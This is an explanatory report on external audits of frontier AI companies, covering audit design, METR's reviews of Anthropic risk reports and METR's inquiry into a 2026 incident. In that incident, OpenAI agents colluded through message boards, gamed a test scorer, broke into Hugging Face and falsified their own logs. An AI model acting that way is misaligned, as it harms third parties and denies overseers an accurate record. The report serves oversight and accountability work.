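# External audits of frontier AI developers: who commissions them, who conducts them and what stays hidden

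## What an external audit is and the choices that define one

An external audit of an AI company is an examination of its systems, practices or claims by an outside body, using information that the company does not publish. This report covers audits of frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. These companies test their own models and publish many of the results, but outsiders mostly have to take those results on trust. Pressure for stronger checks grew in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). In September, executives of six technology companies signed a document at the White House promising, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if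 an AI model is safe* (2026).

The "or" in that promise leaves open what kind of scrutiny the model will get, because auditors and evaluators do different jobs. In an evaluation, researchers test what a model can do or tends to do, usually by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. Verification means checking whether one specific claim is true. If a developer announces that its new model cannot write working attack code, giving the model a batch of hacking tasks is an evaluation, while confirming that the tested model was the one customers later received is verification. An audit can include both, but it also examines the company, for instance who approved the release and whether staff followed the company's own safety policy. An investigation is an audit that starts from an event, such as a break-in, and determines what happened and what the company should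 change.

Definitions of an audit vary. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a structured check of an organisation's past or present behaviour against existing standards, regulations or norms. This definition is hard to apply to AI, where standards are still limited. In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Miranda Bogen counted two or three definitions from other speakers that day and warned that confusion about the word could lead to laws that do not achieve their goals.

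The most detailed definition comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), a paper with authors from more than two dozen organisations. It defines frontier AI auditing as work in which a third party verifies developers' claims about safety and security and evaluates their systems and practices against relevant standards. "Evaluation" here includes measuring companies as well as models. The auditor must have "deep, secure access to non-public information", partly because a developer may run its most dangerous systems only inside the company, where tests of public products cannot reach them. According to the paper, this practice did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though it places a few recent reviews on the lowest of its four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. "External audit" is a wider term that also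 covers shallower examinations.

An external audit also differs from a company's internal audit function, which *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes as a standard part of listed firms and banks. Internal auditors check governance, risk management and controls, report directly to the board, and can in principle look at anything in the company. A company can outsource this whole function to another firm, so an audit done by outsiders is not necessarily external. The distinction depends on whom the auditor answers to, and an external auditor is supposed to give assurance to people who have no other way to check, rather than to those who run the company.

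A handful of organisations do much of this work or try to set its terms:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and has investigated an incident at OpenAI.
- Apollo Research evaluates models for deception and "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions.
- Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that runs evaluations and incident investigations and builds tools for studying model behaviour.
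- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit it and its American counterpart with finding safety issues that developers then addressed.
- AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) is a think tank that Miles Brundage co-founded to promote audits and work out standards for them. It does not want to be an audit firm, as Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported, although Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, mentions plans for pilot audits.
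- The AI Evaluator Forum is an industry group. Its first standard, AEF-1, covers the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work, and Brundage regards it as an early "bronze standard".

### Five choices

Anyone designing an audit has to decide who starts it, who sets its scope, who picks and pays the auditor, what the auditor can see or compel, and who controls publication. One agreement from November 2026 specifies each of these. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week exercise, due to start in early December, in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and review the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

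An audit's commissioner is the party that starts it, which can be the developer, a regulator, a legislature, a funder or the auditor itself. When AVERI launched in January 2026, Brundage told Kahn that no one was forcing AI companies to work with outside experts and that they "kind of write their own rules". He expected large customers, insurers and investors to push for audits, for instance by making one a condition of an insurance policy. Even under such pressure, the developer may still commission the audit, and the commissioner strongly influences the remaining choices. OpenAI could have declined Transluce's pilot, which rests on a voluntary agreement.

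An audit's scope is the questions, systems, period and records it may cover, and it determines what a finding can mean. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion for a light audit: in three weeks, using the model's ordinary programming interface, the auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A reader who overlooks the limits on time and access will think the model is harmless. The paper calls this mistake "abstraction error", which means treating a part as if it were enough to judge the whole. Transluce's scope is similarly narrow. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's tests are sound, but the question of how OpenAI uses the results to decide on a release is left until 2027, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026).

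Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor are separate powers, though one party often holds both. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace, but OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. An auditor that charges no fee can still have financial ties to the company. METR takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products, but according to NPR, it has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

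An auditor's access can range from sending questions to a model, through reading its intermediate reasoning, to inspecting its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and the company's records, and speaking to the people who keep them. Access also varies in length. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, whereas under AEF-1 an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A private auditor gets only what the developer has agreed to provide. By contrast, government investigators arrive after a plane crash or a chemical explosion with legal authority to demand evidence and preserve records, as Arnold and Llerena, two commentators quoted by Common Dreams in September 2026, pointed out. Transluce may ask for more material as its pilot goes on, but OpenAI decides whether to hand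 it over.

Control of publication matters because even an auditor with excellent access cannot inform the public without the right to publish. This control can also be split between the auditor and the developer. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI will read it before release and can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can, however, report what it asked for and did not get. Apollo Research secured a similar right for its pilot at OpenAI, to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency".

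### Reactive bodies and proactive units

Two types of auditor differ in who starts the audit and who sets its scope. A reactive auditor responds to a request or an incident, and usually works on a question someone else has set. A proactive auditor chooses its own subjects, questions and timing. Many arrangements fall in between, most often because the auditor has some freedom to choose the question but needs the developer's consent to begin.

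Either public officials or private organisations could carry out both reactive and proactive audits. Crash investigators are public officials who act after a crash. Food regulators are also public officials, but Brundage and colleagues describe them taking random samples along the supply chain without waiting for someone to fall ill. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, proposed in 2026 that the American government send third-party evaluators into AI companies both to investigate incidents and to monitor safety practices continuously. He would give both tasks to private organisations partly because he thinks the government lacks the expertise, and partly because he finds officials inside private companies too intrusive.

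Whether the auditor is paid does not determine the type of audit either. METR takes no fees from AI companies, yet it was acting reactively when it looked into the Hugging Face incident. In a bug bounty scheme, by contrast, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its software, but the outsiders decide what to attack and when, within the scheme's rules. They are not auditors in the full sense, since most of them see only the public product.

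The same goes for location. METR and Apollo Research both have agreements to work at OpenAI as embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for a period. Infobae reported that METR may decide what to investigate and how to test the model for one of its two assessments, while Apollo has to keep to models, periods and questions that it agreed with OpenAI. METR is therefore closer to a proactive unit than Apollo, though both will be inside the same company. Neither is fully a proactive unit, because neither could have begun without OpenAI's consent.

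### What developers withhold

An auditor of either type will run into material that the developer wants to keep private. It falls into five kinds:

- trade secrets, such as training methods, proprietary data and internal tools;
- security details, such as how the company guards its model weights or where its safeguards are weak;
- hazardous knowledge, such as detailed accounts of how someone could use a model to make a biological weapon;
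- third parties' data, such as customers' conversations with a model;
- facts that embarrass the company or create legal liability, such as a failed test before a launch or a warning that managers ignored.

Developers can have good reasons to keep trade secrets, security details, hazardous knowledge and third parties' data secret, because readers could use the information to cause harm. A rival could copy a method, a thief could steal the model, a terrorist could build a weapon, and a stranger could read a customer's private messages. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats on these grounds, and that privacy law and export controls restrict some disclosures regardless of what the company wants. These reasons justify keeping the material from the public, but they are much weaker reasons for keeping it from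 an auditor bound to confidentiality, since companies routinely show sensitive records to financial auditors and prospective buyers.

Embarrassing facts harm a company in a different way. Customers, investors, regulators or courts learn something true and act on it, which is what an audit is meant to let them do. Liability is the harder half of this category. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A developer that expects such suits can argue that candid internal records will become exhibits, so staff will stop writing them and auditors will have less to read. That is a real problem, but it is a reason to soften the penalty, which a legislature can do without hiding the fact. Brundage and colleagues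 discuss safe harbours that can reduce or remove the penalty for a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it. They add that an audit can also help a company that behaved responsibly defend itself in court.

The line, then, is fairly clear in principle, but an outsider can seldom see where it falls in practice. One paragraph of an incident log may contain a customer's data, an unpatched weakness and proof that the company knew about the problem for a month. Often a single fact belongs to two kinds. Suppose a filter meant to block questions about biological weapons misses one attempt in ten. Publishing that number would encourage attackers to keep trying, and it would also reveal that the company oversold its filter. The developer can truthfully call the number a security detail, and a reader who sees only the redaction cannot tell what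 else that label covers.

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce show how much disclosure depends on wording. In Apollo's case, OpenAI may withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but has agreed not to conceal data merely because they are unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. This nearly rules out embarrassment as a ground for secrecy, but the word "merely" still lets OpenAI withhold an unfavourable fact that also touches on intellectual property. Unlike the other grounds, technical infeasibility concerns the effort of disclosure, not whether it would hurt anyone. Transluce describes looser redaction terms, under which OpenAI may request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information". On its face, that phrase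 covers any fact the company has not already published, including embarrassing ones. Someone has to compare the public report with the full one to tell whether a particular cut was justified. In Transluce's pilot, the full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce describes as independent but which is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

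## Audits ordered by the developer

Most outside examinations of frontier models begin when the developer approaches an evaluator. The two agree on a scope and sign a contract that binds the evaluator to secrecy. The evaluator then tests a model or reads a draft report. The developer checks the evaluator's text for confidential material, and the public gets a summary.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes one such review. On 11 February 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft of a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. The two teams talked in a shared Slack channel, and METR asked for more information on over two dozen points. METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March, and the next day METR sent an updated review for the company to check. METR published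 its review on 12 March. By then customers had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks, and METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without those weeks free of major incidents. METR would not have had that evidence if Anthropic had needed the review before releasing the model.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, describes several purposes for using outside assessors. They may confirm the company's work by checking its tests and reasoning, test a safety claim with their own methods, or supplement the company's staff with expertise it lacks. Assessors who supplement the staff barely provide a check, since they are helping to produce the company's assessment, but a developer can truthfully call all of this third-party assessment. According to the Forum, developers choose the timing and depth of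 each exercise.

### Testing before release

The best-known early examples date from 2023, when METR, then called ARC Evals, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI gave the team access to several versions of GPT-4 but not the released one, which could handle longer texts. The team also could not train the model further on a particular task (fine-tuning). A model that fails at a task may succeed after a little extra training or when it can handle longer texts, so a failure by the early GPT-4 was poor evidence that the released version would fail too.

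METR said in 2024 that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, and that these exercises, which some people had taken for audits, were informal pilots or research collaborations. A nondisclosure agreement covered everything, so METR was neither allowed nor required to share its findings outside the companies. There was no formal expectation that its results would affect the release decision, and it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. METR added that its priority was to develop the science of evaluations for governments, companies or other auditors to apply, and that it could succeed without being an auditor.

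By the time METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it could partly make up for information it could not see. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), it used AI to read the model's written reasoning, which helped it judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose and also exposed many cases of cheating. METR also had OpenAI fill in an "assurance checklist" about facts that only the developer would know and that could make the test results misleading.

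METR printed a similar checklist in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It asks the company to confirm, among other things, that:

- nobody has trained the model in a way that silently weakens a dangerous capability;
- METR's access is good enough to match the best performance the company has seen internally;
- training has not penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception or cheating, which could teach it to hide them.

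The answers are attestations, so METR can rely on them only as far as it trusts the company. To make a false answer riskier, METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the completed checklist, so that anyone who knew an answer was false could object.

METR has continued to test models before release. Its *Updates* page lists summaries of its evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September. In a January 2025 essay, METR argued that testing before release does not adequately manage AI risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public uses it. The Hugging Face attack supports that argument, since the models responsible had escaped from a test environment at OpenAI.

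An evaluator can also check the developer's tests instead of running new ones. The simplest way is to repeat them, which the Frontier Model Forum notes often reveals coding mistakes or scores that change with slight rewording of a question. But repeating tests is expensive, and the scores rarely match exactly because models do not give the same answer every time. A cheaper method is to review the design of the tests, though this cannot catch errors that appear only when the tests run. A reviewer might ask whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. METR did this kind of review for OpenAI's gpt-oss models in 2025 and published its recommendations along with OpenAI's follow-up.

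### Reviewing the company's own risk report

A risk report is the developer's written argument about how dangerous its models are. The reviewer follows that argument from the test results to the conclusion and looks for weak steps. METR published five such reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

The first dealt with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which had concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR received the unredacted report, a draft review by another Anthropic team, samples of data from behavioural tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen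 the company's checklist answers, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic agreed and called for volunteers, but METR had done only one interview by the time it published.

The checklist still led to a correction. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The correction mattered because Anthropic relied on that reasoning to show that the model was not hiding anything.

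METR agreed with Anthropic in October 2025, and again in March, May and November 2026, that the catastrophic risk under review was low, but it was less satisfied with the company's reasons. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied partly on staged scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave. METR thought the model could probably recognise such scenarios as artificial, which would make good behaviour in them less informative. METR also listed several kinds of misbehaviour, some of which Anthropic's assessment had missed. On METR's own tasks, for instance, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, although METR did not check the two models in the same way. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests.

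The sharpest dispute was over a staff survey. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer measure the limits of its abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on the opinions of 16 employees to argue that the model could not automate research. It asked them whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five again and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

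METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists the problems with this. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 negative answers and one missing. The lowest probability option was "<50%", so an employee who saw a 49 per cent chance would have counted as a no. The survey's title and opening lines told staff that their answers would help decide whether the model fell under a stricter safety level. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied high risk, which might have pushed them to lower their estimates, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

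METR (2026), summarising the original version of that review, wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a whole field of research. METR's assurance therefore came largely from its own knowledge of the model, which is easy to miss when only its agreement is reported.

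Anthropic revised its reports in response. During the 2025 review, METR's list shrank from six significant issues to three and from 17 minor ones to nine, mostly because of revisions. Revisions to the Opus 4.6 report removed two significant issues and six minor ones. In May 2026 METR published two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would correct the survey count, and told readers to prefer the first. If METR had published only the second, readers would have seen a cleaner report and a milder review, with little sign of what was wrong with the first draft.

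METR dropped or downgraded other objections because of explanations Anthropic gave it privately, which readers have to take on trust. For example, Anthropic told METR that a test of Opus 4.6's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model would probably score lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's stealth, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

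Anthropic's formal power over METR's text was greater than the use it made of it, until November 2026:

| Review published | Subject | Anthropic's rights over the text | What Anthropic had METR change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Check before publication, under a secrecy agreement | Nothing |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Redaction and veto | The wording of one minor issue |
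| May 2026 | Automated research, Opus 4.6 | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August 2026 report | Redaction and veto | No redactions; minor edits after feedback |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August 2026 report, with a companion assessment | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the key evidence in the companion assessment |

METR also judged the cuts that Anthropic made to its own reports. It asked whether the stated reason for each cut was true, whether the cut struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether the missing material affected any disagreement. Anthropic labelled four of the five cuts in the Opus 4.6 report as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of these four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could have published part of another passage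 with little downside. It accepted that disclosure would not have improved the public's understanding of the risk much.

The October 2026 review was narrower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls the work "relatively lightweight". METR had far more to work from for the November documents. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by Chan and Huamani, reports that METR studied internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that the company's own AI was responsible, but warned that the speed-up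 might not extend to messier work.

The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could state its broad conclusions and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals a roadmap and so increase the danger METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, and it will apply to any audit of this subject, because the best evidence of what makes AI research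 faster is also what competitors would most want.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Smaller evaluators work on weaker terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. But NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic is sorting evaluators into three tiers, and that those in the lowest do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest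 tier.

### Checking compliance with a safety framework

A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do when a model has them. Outsiders can read these documents but have trouble telling whether a company follows them. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) examine having an independent party check. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company. They also expect expense, reputational harm and a risk of leaks, and think that practices from other industries can reduce these.

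Their paper breaks the design into six questions:

- Who conducts the review?
- What information may the reviewer use?
- How does the reviewer judge compliance?
- What does the public learn?
- How do the findings affect development and release?
- When does the review take place?

For each question they suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. METR's experience shows how much the choice can matter when deciding what information a reviewer gets. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle over its risk report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of breaches of its policy related to sabotage. A light compliance review would record that answer, while a more thorough one would inspect the reporting channel and ask employees in private whether they trust it enough to use it. Timing and consequences also depend on each other,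 because a review completed after release can change the next decision but cannot stop the release of the model it examined.

A governance body, rather than management, can order the review. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 report but had not. He thinks it should at least do so next time. A reviewer who answered to the Trust would still work for part of Anthropic's governance, but not for the executives whose conduct was in question.

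A compliance review checks a company against a policy the company wrote itself, so a company with an undemanding policy can pass every year. The policy can also change between reviews. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. There may be good reasons to move a threshold as knowledge improves, but a reviewer has to establish which version was in force on a given day before deciding whether a model crossed it.

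### Minimum terms

A developer that dislikes one evaluator's conditions can invite another, so evaluators have tried to agree on a minimum set. One result is the AEF-1 standard, but a developer can still offer far less time than it often calls for, as OpenAI did when it gave SecureBio a few days with Astra. In October 2026 METR proposed its own terms. According to NDTV, it wants developers to allow private interviews with staff, let assessments be published promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. The 2025 review fell short of these terms on interviews, and the veto Anthropic held in later reviews could have blocked publication. METR had said in March that it wanted companies' future checks to cover only redactions.

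An agreed minimum helps only if evaluators refuse contracts that fall below it, which is hard for a small organisation whose work depends on access to unreleased models.

### Credibility and constraint

Some critics who worry about extinction from AI think that evaluators do more harm than good. They argue that an evaluation protects people only if someone must act on a bad result, and they know of no model that a company had to withhold because of an outside evaluation. They also think the practice reverses the burden of proof, because companies carry on until an outsider shows that a system is dangerous, when the companies should have to show that it is safe. And because evaluators need the companies' goodwill to get access, they say, the evaluators' work serves as public relations.

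Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, supports a role for outside evaluators but thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" overstates what anyone can do. Companies do not make standardised claims about losing control of AI that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape control. If she is right, even an honest and independent auditor could mislead people by giving a confident verdict.

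Defenders of evaluators reply that a law requiring safety tests needs people who know how to run them. If those people already exist, legislators only have to make a voluntary practice compulsory. They also point out that the European Union, California and New York now have AI laws, and credit evaluators with helping to bring about some of them. METR's 2024 statement fits this reply, since it described METR's methods as tools for whoever ends up doing the auditing, including governments.

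METR's reviews of Anthropic are evidence against the charge that audits ordered by the developer are public relations. METR exposed a miscounted survey, called the evidence in a published report inadequate, and contradicted the company on whether its models had reached a warning threshold. The reviews also come closer than model testing to the burden of proof that the critics want, because Anthropic has to argue that the risk is low and METR judges the argument. But Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months when METR found in May 2026 that the argument did not support its conclusion, and the result was a revised report. The terms METR has described give it access and some freedom to publish, but no power to delay a release.

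## Investigations opened on request or after an incident

After an incident or a request, a reactive auditor and whoever opened the case first agree on terms of reference, which set the scope of the inquiry. Someone has to preserve the evidence before the company's systems overwrite it. The auditor then investigates and writes a report, and ideally someone later checks whether the company fixed the problem. When METR reviews a risk report, it can test the company's written argument, but an incident investigator has to reconstruct what happened from records that belong to the AI company under investigation.

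### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an AI agent (a model that takes many steps on its own) has to break into a practice target. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They began organising on 8 July and attacked from 11 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

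OpenAI announced that METR would assess how the models had behaved, and the two agreed on terms on 29 July. The team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI first offered the team two days at its offices. After the team's first private report, OpenAI invited it back for two days in early August to clear up questions about how the company had assembled the data. After a second report listed gaps in the records, OpenAI offered two more days in mid-August and a fuller set of records. The researchers could read the agents' logs only inside the offices, where they stayed until ten at night, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR published its findings on 26 August.

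The terms allowed seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them for internal work or only for testing?
- What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did that change over the course of the incident?
- Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
- Did separate copies of the models work together, and how?
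- Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had proposed a day earlier. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It is a reasonable question, but its answer could shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

The agreement did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material METR saw came from 7 July or later. But OpenAI had said in a conference talk that agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May and had continued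 breaking into the company's own systems after 13 July.

### Reading the records

On its first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts, which are logs of an agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, it received 1,196 transcripts that matched a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and estimated that its records now covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

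The extra visits changed the findings. Until the third one, the team thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to other agents. Cotra told The Indian Express that the researchers didn't grasp the agents' complex organisation until their last day. If OpenAI had kept to the two days it first offered, METR would probably have missed much of this.

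Nobody had secured the evidence with an outside investigation in mind. By 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages, but could not rule it out because it had no transcripts from those days, which fell outside the agreed period. This left a small doubt even about messages from within the period. The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In roughly 7 per cent of them, an agent had made the log show a different command from the one it ran, though every case METR found was a small and obvious experiment. In October METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' activity as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

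About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls the "highly-persistent internal model". METR could not question this model. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. There are obvious security reasons for this, but it meant that METR could not put the model back in the same situation, change one detail and see whether it attacked again. METR also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset, although OpenAI supplied additional ones several times. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming.

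There were over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), which was too much for three people to read in six days. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had itself supplied about 5 per cent of the attackers. OpenAI provided the computing for free, which METR estimated was worth about $400,000, and raised the speed limit on the team's use of the model tenfold between the first visit and the third.

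The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers could check only in part. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when it made an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysts' main fault was credulity, since they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials and labelled its work misleadingly, but the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR admitted that its method would not reliably have caught an analyst that was lying.

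METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the available time without AI. More days on site would have allowed more checking, but no realistic extension would have let three people read everything. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt said after publication that he lacked good ways to understand what AI systems are doing when many of them work together. Future investigators will have this problem however much time and access the company gives them.

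### What METR concluded and what critics missed

METR found that many of the agents had received unsolvable tasks because of a mistake in the exercises. To get a passing score anyway, they worked together to find a general way to fool the automated scorer. Some risked failing their own task to learn something useful to the group. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment, and many looked for ways to falsify their own records.

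METR concluded that the agents seemed to have broken in mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's first account, reported by The Decoder in July, was that they had done so to steal the solutions to the test. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got an answer illegitimately. As far as METR understood, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. Guarding the answers more closely would not have prevented the break-in, because the agents could already produce them.

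Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the inquiry covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought that examining the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure would reveal more about how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it. Redwood's chief scientist had been on the team, which gives his criticism some weight. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejected the idea that AI companies need special protection from scrutiny. She said that outside examiners get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though the makers of those systems also care about their intellectual property.

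OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in, supported publication and would use what it had learned to support future investigations better. It also published its own 38-page report, which covers the full two months but in less depth than METR's 91-page report on a narrower period. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the terms of METR's investigation, so the public has only OpenAI's account of most of the incident.

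METR also acknowledged being aware during the investigation that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. It said this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, but that it stands by its conclusions.

### The investigation METR had proposed

On 28 July, a day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigations of this kind. According to The Decoder's summary, METR proposed that companies log incidents systematically and examine the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. In May, METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

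The proposal divides the questions into two groups. The first concerns what the agents did: which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The second concerns causes. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the causes. OpenAI's terms allowed most of the questions in the first group and none in the second.

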